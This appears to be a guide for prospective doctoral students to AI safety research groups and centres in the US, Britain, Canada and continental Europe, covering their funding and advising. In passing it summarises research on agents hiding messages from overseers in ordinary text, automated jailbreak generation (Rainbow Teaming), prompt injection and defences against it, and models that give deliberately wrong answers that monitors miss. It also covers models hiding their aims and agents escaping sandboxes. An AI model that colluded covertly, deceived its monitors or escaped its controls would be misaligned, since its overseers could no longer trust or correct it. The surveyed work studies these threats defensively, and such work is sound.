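At the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Sharon Li has worked for years on detecting when models face inputs they cannot handle reliably. In 2025 her group studied hallucinations, the false statements that language models make with confidence. The researchers slightly adjusted a model's internal calculations to push true and false answers further apart, so that a simple test could distinguish them. The method needed only a few labelled examples and did not change the model's parameters.

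The University of Southern California (USC) is strong in control, the study of keeping machines such as aircraft and robots stable. Tang (2026) reported in February that three of its professors, Mahdi Soltanolkotabi, Paria Rashidinejad and Stephen Tu, had begun working together on AI safety. They share the problem of systems that have to rely on too little data. In a 2025 paper with Yuandong Tian, then at Meta, Rashidinejad studied models that learn from comparisons between answers. One answer may have won three comparisons out of three and another 80 out of 100. The first has the better record, but it rests on much less evidence and may be due to luck, so their method gives such cases less weight. Tu's robots have a similar difficulty in situations that their few training demonstrations didn't cover.

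### What a single lab can do

A professor with six students can change the whole lab's subject within a year without asking anybody. Hadfield-Menell has published on copyright law, contracts between AI systems, recommendation software and deepfake videos. A centre could cover the same range, but it would usually need a professor and a budget for each subject, and it would have promised its funders a plan. Bowman needed only a blog post and a dozen willing colleagues to start.

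Students in small labs also see more of their adviser. In a large centre, a famous director may have little time for them, and they learn mostly from postdocs. Time with an adviser matters most in the first two years, when students can't yet tell which ideas are bad.

Small labs struggle with work that needs steady upkeep. Hadfield-Menell's group has released software and datasets along with its papers, but maintaining something like the AI Risk Repository would occupy most of the lab. Small labs also have no one to replace a professor who falls ill, loses interest in the subject or takes another job.

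### When the professor leaves

Professors leave for companies, for other universities, or because they didn't get tenure. The effect on a student depends mostly on how far along she is. A first-year student can usually find another supervisor without much loss, and a fifth-year student can often finish over video calls. It is hardest for students in between, who have committed to a subject but don't have enough papers for a dissertation.

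Professors who join a company often go on leave and keep their university title. In 2024, while already at Anthropic, Bowman was still advising research at NYU but had stopped taking new students. Jacob Pfau, whom Bowman and He He supervised together, now has He He as his only listed adviser (NYU Center for Data Science's *Jacob Pfau*). This arrangement makes a departure less disruptive because the second supervisor already knows the work, whereas a student with one supervisor would have to persuade someone new to take them on.

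When a professor moves to another university, her students can often go too. They may have to apply again and repeat courses or exams, and students from abroad need new visa papers. Some universities let students who move still earn their degree from the university they left. Those who stay keep their friends and their flat, but the new supervisor is likely to steer the dissertation towards her own interests.

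A federal grant formally belongs to the university, but when a professor leaves, the funder will often let the grant and the salaries it pays move too. A fellowship in the student's own name is safer for the student. Casper had one at MIT from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Stephen Casper* (2025).

NYU's linguistics faculty admits students collectively, and students choose a supervisor after they arrive, as Davidson explains to applicants. A department that admits students this way has accepted responsibility for them from the beginning. Where a single professor picks and pays a student, the other professors may feel less responsible for her.

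### Questions for an applicant

The best time to ask these questions is after an offer, when the lab wants the applicant to accept. Before that, professors may not reply. Hadfield-Menell asks applicants to fill in a form instead of emailing him.

- If you left, who would supervise me, and have you asked them? A name is a good answer. "We would work something out" is what everybody says.
- Which professors would be willing to co-supervise me from the start?
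- Do you have tenure? A title doesn't settle this, since MIT also has associate professors without tenure, as MIT EECS's *Department of EECS Announces 2026 Promotions* shows.
- Who has joined in the past two years, and what are they working on? This will reveal whether the group on the website still exists.
- Is my pay tied to your grant, and what happens to it if the grant moves?
- Who chose the last three projects? In some labs the students do. In others the professor has promised a funder a result and needs someone to produce it.
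- Where did everyone go, including those who left without a degree? Of the former members in He He's *PhD students*, all three with doctorates went to companies (Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind) and all three postdocs became professors. Danqi Chen at Princeton publishes a similar list (Chen, in *Danqi Chen*). Lists like these tend to leave out people who quit.

Some professors have written about how they advise students. *Advising Statement* (Li, 2023) describes Li's approach to mentoring and the traits of students who do well and are happy in her lab. It helps to read such a statement before asking a current student, without the professor present, how much of it is true.

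## Groups at Oxford, Cambridge and London

Britain's best-known technical groups are at Oxford, Cambridge, University College London (UCL) and Imperial College London, and many projects involve several of the four. The British government runs the AI Security Institute, which recruits from these universities, and since June 2026 it has funded two national AI labs led by professors from these groups.

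### Oxford

OATML, Yarin Gal's group in Oxford's computer science department, studies how to tell when a model is likely to be wrong. Gal began this work at Cambridge with Zoubin Ghahramani. They used dropout, a training technique that switches off a random set of a network's units at each step. If you leave dropout on after training and run the same input many times, the spread of the answers estimates the model's uncertainty. For example, if a hospital's model finds a tumour in 97 of 100 runs on one scan and in 55 of 100 on another, the second scan needs a doctor's review more urgently. The group has since adapted the idea to chatbots with semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning.

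William Gitta Lugoloobi and Chris Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute found that a model's internal activity, before it starts writing, helps predict whether it will answer correctly. They used this to send each question to the most suitable model, which cut costs by up to 70%. They also found that models struggle with different problems than people do, so a person's sense of difficulty is a poor guide to which answers to check.

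Gal also works on open-weight models. In 2025 he, Stephen Casper and colleagues at the AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a nonprofit lab, published *Deep Ignorance*. They removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data instead of trying to remove the knowledge from a finished model. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on such texts. The unlearning methods that Casper helped to test at MIT failed within 16 steps, though the set-ups differed. A filtered model can still use dangerous material that someone pastes into the prompt.

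Philip Torr's engineering group became known for its work in computer vision, and some of its members now study the security of AI agents that talk to each other. In 2024 Torr, Christian Schroeder de Witt and others asked whether two agents could collude by hiding messages in ordinary text. Two trading agents might hide a price tip in a remark about the weather. Most of the models they tested were bad at this, but GPT-4 was clearly better than earlier ones. An overseer can have another model paraphrase every message. This tends to destroy hidden codes, but it also loses detail the agents may legitimately need.

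Jakob Foerster's lab, FLAIR, specialises in agents that learn simultaneously. In 2018 Foerster and his colleagues trained agents to account for how their own moves would change what the other agent learned. In a repeated game where each player gains by cheating, these agents learned to cooperate and to punish cheating, while ordinary learning agents ended up cheating.

Foerster also helped develop Rainbow Teaming, a way of finding attacks on chatbots, with Tim Rocktäschel of UCL and researchers at Meta. The program sorts prompts into a grid by kind of harm, such as fraud, and style of attack, such as role play. It takes a prompt from one square, has a language model rewrite it for another, and keeps the new version only if a judging model finds that it draws a more harmful reply than the prompt already there. The grid gradually fills with strong and varied attacks. On every model the team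 tried, more than 90% of the attacks worked, and training a model on them made it more resistant to attack.

### Cambridge

David Krueger ran Cambridge's most visible alignment lab, in the engineering department, from 2021 until he left for Montreal in 2024. The lab was best known for its work on goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Krueger and his co-authors trained an agent on a video game where a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, because it had learned to go right, which had always led to the coin during training.

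The lab also took in early-career researchers. ERA Fellowship's *Our Fellows* lists Karim Abdel Sadek, now a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, as an intern at the lab. His project tried to prevent goal misgeneralisation by changing which levels the agent practises on. The training program favours levels with high regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. If one level in a thousand has its coin in the middle, an agent that always runs right does badly there, so the program gives it more such levels. In tests on simple grid worlds, this worked better than choosing levels at random, though not perfectly.

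In 2024 Krueger's student Usman Anwar led a survey of open problems in making language models safe. It lists more than 200 research questions and is a reasonable place for a new doctoral student to look for a topic.

Cambridge still had plenty of relevant expertise after Krueger left, but no obvious successor to his lab. In engineering, Adrian Weller has long worked on making machine learning fair, robust and easier to interpret. In computer science, Cambridge's strength is security. Nicholas Boucher, Ross Anderson and colleagues showed in 2021 that invisible characters and look-alike letters could fool language software. The altered text looked normal to a reader, but one such character could noticeably damage a translation, and three could break most of the systems they tried. Anderson, who had led the university's security research for decades, died in 2024.

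Cambridge's governance centres are now better known outside the field than its alignment research. Applicants who want a technical project there would do better to find a willing supervisor before considering which group to join.

### University College London and Imperial

Rocktäschel's lab at UCL, DARK, did some of the strongest experimental work on debate as a form of scalable oversight. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues, including Rocktäschel and Sam Bowman, had two copies of a language model argue for different answers to a question about a long story. The judge could not read the story and relied on the debaters' arguments and quotations from it. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. The debaters' only advantage was having read the story, so the result is weaker evidence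 about debaters that are cleverer than their judges.

UCL's other work is spread across departments. In electronic engineering, Ilija Bogunovic, Laura Toni and two colleagues offered doctoral research on making AI safe and robust in engineering problems, according to UCL's *Project Shield*. Its AI Centre, in computer science, has recruited students to apply formal verification.

Alessio Lomuscio's group at Imperial works on verification, the kind of research that the Stanford Center for AI Safety grew out of. Many proofs about image-recognition models cover only tiny changes to each pixel, but a self-driving car has to recognise a pedestrian from a new angle or half hidden behind a van. In 2023 Lomuscio and Harleen Hanspal used a second model, which had learned how real images vary, to define a range of such changes, so that they could check the recognition model's answer across the whole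 range. The proof holds only for the changes that the second model represents.

The group normally discusses funding only once an applicant has a place, according to Imperial College London's *PhD Opportunities*, so students should look into it early. One source of funding has been the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI, which King's College London leads with Imperial. Its students work with symbolic AI, in which programs reason with explicit rules and facts that a person can read.

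Imperial also has a company-backed lab, the Thomson Reuters–Imperial Frontier AI Research Lab, which launched in May 2026 with safety as one of its subjects, according to the AI Centre's *News and Announcements*. Alessandra Russo, an Imperial computer scientist, directs it.

### The two national labs

BOLD and SOFAIR are the two labs that share up to £60 million from UKRI.

| | BOLD | SOFAIR |
|---|---|---|
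| Full name | British Open-Ended Learning and Discovery Lab | Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab |
| Director | Jakob Foerster, Oxford | David Barber, UCL |
| Partners | UCL, Imperial | Cambridge, Oxford, Edinburgh |
| First grant | About £8 million | About £8 million |
| Possible total over six years | Up to £30 million | About the same, if the labs share the money equally |
| Main aim | New ways for AI to learn | New model designs that run on ordinary hardware |

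BOLD brings together five existing groups. FLAIR and Shimon Whiteson's WhiRL are at Oxford, DARK and Toni's LASP are at UCL, and Antoine Cully's robotics group, AIRL, is at Imperial. The University of Oxford puts the total at more than 80 researchers, most of whom presumably already had jobs or student places. The new researchers are 12 fellows and 18 doctoral students.

The new UK AI Research Lab at Oxford has three research programmes. One looks for alternatives to backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, which adjusts each connection according to how much it contributed to an error. Another covers AI that works with people, for example as a scientific assistant, and the third covers robots that learn from little data. The University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* (2026) also says the lab will openly release training software, model weights,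 benchmarks and evaluation data.

SOFAIR grew out of a research hub on generative AI that Barber already directed. Niven's *David Barber to lead national research lab to make AI more accessible* reports that many of the hub's members joined the new lab. Its Oxford partners include Gal and Michael Wooldridge, who studies multi-agent systems. The lab is building an open-source model that handles several kinds of data, which it will use to test its ideas. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers join landmark UK Initiative to build next-generation open-source AI* reports that the lab's doctoral students are based at UCL, receive four years of funding, and make long visits to the other universities.

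Almost three-quarters of BOLD's £30 million still depends on a UKRI review planned for autumn 2026. UKRI's original call, *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, was for a single lab. In that call, UKRI aimed to announce the result by early February 2027, with a five-year grant to follow in May.

This explains why BOLD's fellowships last only 12 months, although it wants senior researchers who will help to run the lab and offers them up to £84,663 a year. ELLIS's *BOLD Fellow in London / Oxford* (2026), an advertisement on the site of a European network of AI researchers, mentions "potential contract extensions", but someone who left a permanent job for a fellowship would be taking a risk. Twelve fellows at the top salary would cost about £1 million a year before pensions and other costs. The first grant can cover that, so the doubt is about funding for the second year.

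The advertisement also promises "full academic freedom", but in its call UKRI expected monthly meetings with the lab until the review, and a seat for its research council on the lab's leadership board. The government can also move its own urgent work ahead of the lab's on the national supercomputers. These terms don't let officials choose the experiments, but a lab waiting for £22 million will probably listen carefully to what officials say. UKRI may have changed some of the terms when it decided to fund two labs.

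BOLD has 3 million GPU hours for its first 18 months, equivalent to about 230 GPUs running continuously, and hopes to reach 5,000 GPUs. The chipmaker AMD plans to provide up to £5 million in support over the same period, according to ITPro's *AMD pledges support for Oxford frontier AI research lab*.

Neither SOFAIR nor BOLD is mainly a safety lab. SOFAIR comes closer to being one, because it wants models that reason more reliably, recognise their own uncertainty and can explain themselves. Ministers presented both labs as a way to make AI cheaper and reduce Britain's dependence on a few foreign firms. In June BOLD's leaders spoke of systems that operate "safely and effectively", a goal common to most engineering. By October Nvidia had pledged $250 million of computing for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, part of it for the two labs. In the announcement, Foerster said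 that "AI safety as an afterthought is no longer appropriate". He may well mean it, given his work on attacks. BOLD's commitment will be clearer once it is known whether it hires fellows to work on safety full-time.

Success could make some safety problems harder. Many plans for controlling dangerous AI assume that training it takes enormous data centres, which governments can find. A method that trained equally capable models on cheap hardware would weaken those plans, and nobody can recall a model's weights after release. But people who design a new kind of model can build in safeguards from the start, and open weights let outsiders check the result. The labs' first models will probably be much weaker than the companies', so the danger is small for now. Filtering the training data, as Gal and his colleagues did, would be a sensible precaution before any release.

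### Next door to the AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, tests advanced models, often before companies release them. Its ties to these universities date from its start as a taskforce in 2023, when it recruited Gal as a research director and Krueger helped plan its research.

Researchers move quite easily between the universities and the institute. Oliver Sourbut studied the oversight of AI agents at Oxford and has also worked at the institute on the risk that people lose control of AI, according to MATS's *Oliver Sourbut*. The institute has drawn technical talent into government even though companies pay more, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Universities benefit when people return with experience of models that few academics see, but they lose out when a good postdoc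 leaves halfway through a project.

The clearest example of a joint paper is a study of political persuasion that the AI Security Institute features among its main work. Kobi Hackenburg, who belonged to both the institute and the Oxford Internet Institute, led it with colleagues from several universities. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to chatbots about political questions, an experiment that a single professor's lab would struggle to pay for. Further training for persuasion could make a model up to 51% more persuasive, but the changes that increased persuasiveness also tended to reduce accuracy.

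The institute also funds research jointly with the research councils. In October 2024 it opened a £4 million round with EPSRC and Innovate UK, UKRI's business arm, offering up to £200,000 a project. Its larger Alignment Project pays university researchers too. A professor can apply to the institute for money, write papers with its staff and see her students take jobs there. This is convenient, but it leaves British groups exposed to changes in one department's priorities. When ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Researchers on those subjects lost a natural partner, though they kept their jobs and academic freedom.

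The institute's own access is also fragile. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. A student who joins one of its projects should ask at the start who must approve the paper, and whether she could use the results in her dissertation if a company objected.

In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Some of the money will go on staff, and many of the obvious candidates are doctoral students and postdocs in the groups above.

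## Groups in Canada and continental Europe

Britain's two national labs draw on professors from several universities. Canada has done this on a larger scale since 2017, when the federal government committed $125 million to recruiting researchers and supporting three AI institutes, according to the Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The institutes are Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. (Canadian sums here are in Canadian dollars.)

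Under this arrangement, a university employs the professor and grants her students their degrees, and she also joins an institute with colleagues from other universities. A Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a publicly funded five-year award run by the research organisation CIFAR, helps to pay for her and her lab. If the award ends, she has less money for students but is still a professor. CIFAR spent $24 million on chairs for 42 people in May 2026, or about $114,000 a year each (Hemmadi, 2026, *Canada's AI research program names final batch of professors ahead of strategy*).

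Germany has a similar arrangement, the joint appointment, in which a professor holds a university chair while a public research institute pays some or all of her salary. Max Planck and Helmholtz, two of the country's large networks of public research institutes, also hire scientists directly. Switzerland has less need of such arrangements because its two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, give professors a regular budget for staff.

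### Mila and LawZero

Mila had 197 faculty members and 1,222 student researchers in October 2025, according to its *Leading in a New Era*. Only some work on safety, while others design refrigerants or map farmland from satellites.

Siva Reddy's group at McGill tests AI agents. In 2025 he and his colleagues built SafeArena, a set of 250 harmless and 250 harmful tasks for agents that use websites. The harmful tasks include posting false information on a forum, and an agent based on GPT-4o completed 34.7% of them. Also at McGill, Praneet Suresh, Danilo Bzdok and colleagues found that models given meaningless inputs still activated internal units that represent particular concepts. This activity helped to predict when a model would make things up.

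David Krueger, who left Cambridge for the University of Montreal in 2024, works on reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction. He counts advocacy as part of that work, and in 2025 he founded Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. He is on leave from the university for 2026 and is not taking new students. Mila's *David Scott Krueger* does not mention this, so it is worth checking professors' personal websites before applying.

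Yoshua Bengio, Mila's founder, stepped down as its scientific director in March 2025 to spend more time on safety research and international policy, and became an adviser. That June he launched the nonprofit LawZero. Mila incubated it, and many of its researchers have ties to the institute, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

LawZero is building what it calls Scientist AI, a system that predicts and explains but has no goals of its own. In the design that Bengio and his colleagues published in 2025, one part proposes theories to explain the available data, and the other answers questions by weighting each theory by its probability. Such a system could guard an ordinary AI agent, and because it has no goals, it should have no reason to distort its estimates of risk. For example, suppose a company's agent tries to delete an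 old customer database. If the guard estimates a 4% chance of serious harm and the company's limit is 1%, the software blocks the deletion.

One difficulty is that the guard has to understand the consequences of an action about as well as the agent does, which may take a similar amount of computing. Another is that people can easily turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would most likely achieve a goal and then taking that action. LawZero therefore has to control how people use the system as well as how it works.

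This kind of project needs more engineers and computers than a professor's lab can manage. In September 2026, LawZero announced up to $300 million from Canada and Germany for a larger team, its own computers in Canada and an office in Berlin (LawZero, 2026). That is about 11 times the budget of Canada's main programme for academic safety research. LawZero chose to be a nonprofit partly to insulate itself from government pressure, but that insulation will be harder to maintain now that two governments are paying for so much of its work.

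### Toronto and Edmonton

Most of the Vector Institute's safety researchers teach at the University of Toronto. Roger Grosse, who has also worked at Anthropic, studies which training examples lead a model to a particular answer. Retraining the model without each example in turn would take too much computation, so his method estimates how much the answer would change if one example had counted slightly more in training. In 2023 Grosse and his colleagues at Anthropic used it on models with up to 52 billion parameters. The answers of small models depended mostly on texts that shared the same words, while those of large models depended more on texts with related ideas. If a chatbot asks not to be switched off, this method could help show whether the response comes from science fiction in its training data. Researchers outside a company can rarely use the method on its models, because the company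 keeps the training data secret.

Nicolas Papernot, who works on security and privacy, helped develop a reliable way to remove a person's data from a trained model. A hospital with 100,000 patient records could divide them among 20 models and combine their diagnoses by vote. If a patient withdraws her consent, the hospital deletes her record and retrains only the model that used it, which is a twentieth of the work of retraining them all. This guarantees that her record no longer affects the diagnoses. The unlearning methods tested at MIT could not guarantee this. However, each model learns from less data and is probably less accurate.

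Zhijing Jin studies groups of AI agents. In a 2024 experiment she helped lead, agents shared a lake, decided each month how many fish to catch, and could discuss their choices. Agents using the best model kept the fish from running out in fewer than 54% of runs. Jin now has a CIFAR grant to look for mathematical guarantees about how such groups behave. David Duvenaud, another Toronto professor with a CIFAR chair, led safety evaluation work at Anthropic before returning to the university.

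Amii's traditional strength is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from trial and reward. Its two newest safety grants went to statisticians at the University of Alberta. Linglong Kong is testing whether further training can reliably correct a model that has started to cheat or hide its aims. Bei Jiang wants to measure failures so rare that ordinary testing never finds them.

An example illustrates her problem. If a model passes 10,000 test prompts without a failure, a statistician can say with 95% confidence only that it fails fewer than about 3 times in 10,000. At 100 million prompts a day, that still allows up to about 30,000 failures a day. One standard remedy is to test the kinds of prompts likely to cause failures, then weight the results by how rarely those prompts occur. If 1 prompt in 100,000 is a skilled attack and the model fails on 2% of those, attacks cause a failure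 about once in 5 million prompts. The weak point in this estimate is the 1 in 100,000 figure, because nobody knows exactly how common skilled attacks are.

### The Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme

Canada's AI Safety Institute, launched in November 2024, is less centralized than the British one. A government department leads it, the National Research Council does the research the government requests, and CIFAR runs an independent $27 million programme for academics. The programme's directors are Papernot and Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal who is also at Mila.

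The first ten projects received $100,000 each, according to CKPG Today's *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* (2025). Bengio leads one on the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions. Another, CIPHER, helps civil society groups detect coordinated disinformation, and people check what the software finds. By the end of 2025 the programme had funded 12 projects with $2.4 million, as Davidson (2026) reports in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*. The same review describes a studio at Mila that develops safeguards for people who use companion chatbots, and a Vector Institute study of the reliability of 11 leading models.

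*CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) lists four more grants, which CIFAR made through a British-led alignment fund. Three went to Jin, Kong and Jiang, and the fourth went to Yonatan Kahn, a Toronto physicist who will train models on simulated particle physics data. He knows the true quantities behind that data, so he can check whether a model has learned them or only a pattern that happens to fit.

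These are small sums. A grant of $100,000 might support one doctoral student for two or three years, and the programme committed only about 9% of its budget in 2025. The programme has also chosen its subjects cautiously. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reported that the directors would begin with current and emerging risks and leave aside the possibility that a far more intelligent AI could threaten human survival. Kong's project on hidden aims is closer to that question than most of the early projects were. In June 2026 the government promised the institute another $50 million, but that has to cover the institute's own testing of models as well as research.

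### Labs on the continent

Florian Tramèr's lab at ETH Zurich works on the security of machine learning and currently focuses on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti, Tramèr and colleagues at Google introduced a defence called CaMeL. If a user asks an assistant to find their plumber's latest invoice and pay it, one model sees only the request and writes a short program to find the email, read the amount and account number, and pay. Another model reads the email but cannot use any tools, so hidden instructions in the email can't make it take any action. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and applies rules, such as asking the user before it pays an account number found in an email.

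In a standard test of agents, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with proven security, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. It does not detect false information in the data an agent reads, such as an inflated bill from a plumber.

CISPA, in Saarbrücken, is a Helmholtz centre for information security. Its researchers helped describe prompt injection in 2023. In 2025 Xinyue Shen, Yang Zhang and colleagues tested eight hate-speech detectors on more than 7,800 texts written by language models. The detectors did worse on text from newer models, and the strongest attack, which made small changes to the text, got past them about 97% of the time.

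At EPFL in Lausanne, Nicolas Flammarion's group studies the theory of machine learning and how safety training fails. In 2025 his student Thomas Kuntz and colleagues published OS-Harm, a set of 150 tasks for agents that control a whole computer. The tasks cover users who ask for something harmful, attackers who hide instructions, and agents that do damage on their own. The agents complied with many of the harmful requests and occasionally did something unsafe that nobody had asked for.

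In Tübingen, the ELLIS Institute and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems share several group leaders, including Jonas Geiping and Maksym Andriushchenko, who took his doctorate under Flammarion. In a 2025 paper directly relevant to scalable oversight, Geiping and his colleagues measured how often two models make the same mistakes. If a model and its AI overseer are each wrong on 20% of questions and their mistakes are unrelated, they are both wrong on only 4%, and the overseer can catch up to 80% of the model's errors. If they are both wrong on 12%, it can catch at most 40%. They found that mistakes were becoming more alike as models improved, and that AI judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves.

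The Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University in Prague, led by Jan Kulveit, studies what happens when many AI systems and people interact. Krueger and Duvenaud wrote its best-known recent paper, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), with Kulveit and others. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that governments and companies look after people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, it argues, people lose that leverage, even if no AI system rebels. Votes and property are not a reliable safeguard in this account, because they also depend on institutions that need people. The argument is about incentives, and the paper doesn't give a date or a probability.

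Leon Moonen leads the security half of the new centre at Norway's Simula, and Michael Riegler leads the safety half. Riegler and Sushant Gautam have released Simpleaudit, an open-source tool for checking the safety of AI systems. Simula also wants the centre to give the Norwegian authorities independent advice on national security.

### Is the continent stronger in security?

People often say that continental Europe is strong in AI security and weak in alignment, and there are sound reasons to expect this. Security was an established subject there long before chatbots, with its own professors and conferences, and a student who breaks a system has a result that reviewers cannot easily dispute. In October 2025, for example, Tramèr and researchers from several AI companies attacked 12 published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had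 reported almost no successful attacks. The EU's AI Act also helped security research, since it requires high-risk systems to resist attacks. The main private funders of alignment concentrated on Berkeley and Britain.

The labs' publications only partly support the claim. ETH and CISPA are security groups, and EPFL leans that way. Prague is a small alignment group. Tübingen works on both security and alignment, and one of its 2025 findings is as close to the central concerns of alignment as anything from Berkeley. Its researchers found that some models answer dangerous requests with instructions that sound harmful but are deliberately wrong. None of the monitors that read only the answers detected the deception, but a simple test of the models' internal activity did.

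The division is also getting harder to maintain. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction is pursuing someone else's goal, so CaMeL serves the aim of alignment by keeping a system to its user's intentions. However, it does this by restricting the model, without changing the model's own tendencies. Continental Europe still has few groups that study how those tendencies arise in training. Tübingen is a good first place to look for applicants with that interest.

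### A shared institute or a university's own centre

A shared institute can recruit over a wide area, while a university's centre depends mostly on whoever its own departments employ. Three-quarters of the chairs announced in May 2026 were tied to Amii, which helped the University of Alberta hire two researchers from New York University and a biologist from Florida. But the institute can't create a professorship, so each hire has to suit both the institute and a department that needs someone to teach. An institute for all of AI also has no particular reason to choose a safety researcher, and Amii has recently looked for people who can bring AI to other fields.

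Size gives an institute some protection when its leader steps down. Mila replaced Bengio with an interim director on the day it announced his new role, and appointed Hugo Larochelle that September. Russell would be much harder to replace at CHAI. Funding is less secure. In July 2025 CIFAR and the institutes asked for $186 million to extend the chairs to 2036, but they had no firm answer ten months later, when CIFAR allocated the last of the existing money. In June 2026 the government promised to increase the number of chairs to nearly 200. Professors would have kept their posts without the new money, but they could hardly have promised a new student five years of pay.

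Governments also assign tasks to public institutes. BetaKit's *Mila negotiating new federal funding after being tasked with open-source AI file* reports that Mila now handles the open-source part of Canada's AI strategy, for which the minister has promised tens of millions of dollars. Amii has a $13 million programme to teach the public about AI. The three institutes will also share $130 million for turning research into companies, according to University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization*. A small university centre with one private donor may have a narrower agenda, but it is less likely to be given public tasks like these.

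Individual professors have much more freedom than the institutes do. Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia had his chair renewed in the same round as Duvenaud's, when he had just co-founded a company that aims to build self-improving AI. Both belong to Vector. A funder who gives money to an institute like Vector for safety research should therefore specify which people or project the money is for.

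## Starting a new centre

A professor with a willing dean and a first funder can often set up a centre at one university within a year, whereas a shared institute like Vector needs the backing of several universities and a government. The founder has to choose a mission, a host, a director, a first funder, the people to hire and a way to get access to the systems the centre will study. The order of these choices matters because the first funder tends to settle several of the others.

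Three American groups started in very different ways. The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, at Binghamton University, had a large gift and the governor's backing before it had a director. Conceptual Research on Safe AI, at Carnegie Mellon, has a narrow subject and names a single funder. The AI+Human Objectives Initiative (AHOI), at the University of Texas at Austin, grew out of a theme in an older research programme.

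### Mission

A good mission helps a director turn down good proposals that fall outside the centre's focus. Open Philanthropy's 2016 description of the Berkeley centre listed topics such as how a machine could learn values from text and video, and how it should handle goals that contain partly defined words like "health" and "death". A researcher who wanted to make image recognition faster could tell from this list that the work didn't fit the centre.

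The Carnegie Mellon centre's mission is at least as selective. Carnegie Mellon University's *Conceptual Research on Safe AI* argues that early safety work either dealt with the machines of its day, such as self-driving cars that might crash, or reasoned in the abstract about systems nobody had built. Capable chatbots now let researchers run experiments on alignment, which the centre welcomes. But a field that studies only today's models may miss problems that arrive with later ones, so the centre works on the concepts people would need to foresee them. For example, it might ask how a model should bargain with a copy of itself, given that the copy will probably reason the same way. But few experiments can settle such questions, so it is hard for a funder to tell good conceptual work from bad.

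The New York centre's mission has grown since its first announcement. In spring 2026, Binghamton University's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Center for AI Responsibility and Research* listed four pillars: safety and security, transparency, values alignment, and "repeatable science", which means shared datasets and standards that let scientists who use AI reproduce their results. FingerLakes1.com's *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026) reported that when the state launched the centre on 10 November, the list also included hardware security, biosecurity, and applications in medicine and infrastructure.

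Independent testing of the most advanced models is also on the list, and would be enough work for one centre by itself. Greg Morrisett, one of the two interim directors, gave CBS News a much more specific example of what the centre might do. He wants to adapt formal methods, which include formal verification, to stop AI agents escaping their sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run them.

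The centre seems to know that it has to choose a focus. It planned an invitation-only meeting for 12–14 November, according to Binghamton University's *Fall Summit*. Later that month, the university's *Press Releases from the Center of AI Responsibility and Research* included the headline "AI conference gathers experts to sharpen focus for new research center". That is a sensible use of a conference, but it came almost ten months after the first announcement.

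### Host

The host is the department or faculty that employs the centre's staff and signs its grant agreements. A computer science department can supply doctoral students and engineers. A philosophy department may be more patient with non-experimental questions, though it usually has less office space and fewer administrators to spare. Founders tend to choose their own department, which is reasonable as long as the department wants the centre.

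A centre can close if its host department stops supporting it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. By the institute's own account, its host, the Faculty of Philosophy, froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed in April 2024. A willing donor could not have saved it, because the faculty controlled whether it could accept the money.

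Before the first grant arrives, a founder should get written confirmation of who can stop the centre from hiring and who would hear an appeal.

The AI+Human Objectives Initiative (AHOI) at UT Austin avoided depending on one department. It began in 2023 as AI Alignment and Safety, one of three themes in the university's Good Systems programme on ethical AI (UT Austin, *Three Researchers to Focus on Cross-Cutting Themes in Ethical AI*, 2024). By July 2026 it had 13 affiliated professors from eight departments, including four philosophers, three computer scientists, two linguists and an economist (UT Austin, *The AI+Human Objectives Initiative*). No single department head can close a group like that. But an initiative of this kind usually can't admit doctoral students or appoint professors, so it has to persuade a department to do so each time.

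In June, recruiting top researchers to Binghamton was still one of the main purposes of New York's centre, according to Binghamton University's *AI Responsibility and Research*. Five months later the state launched a network of more than 80 researchers who stay at their own institutions, with interim directors from Cornell Tech and Columbia. The founding gift, however, went to Binghamton, the centre's host. Researchers elsewhere who join the network may want to ask whether any of that money can pay their students.

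### Director

When the state announced the New York centre in January 2026, SUNY promised an immediate national search for its leaders. The centre launched in November with Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, Columbia's executive vice president for research, as interim co-directors. Both are computer scientists who have worked on proving that software behaves as it should, so they are well qualified to judge the research. They also know how to get universities to cooperate, which a younger, prominent researcher might not.

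Interim directors of a new centre already have other demanding jobs. They also can't make convincing promises about what the centre will be doing in five years, and a permanent director may want to change the plan. A strong candidate for a post at the centre might reasonably wait to see who becomes the permanent director.

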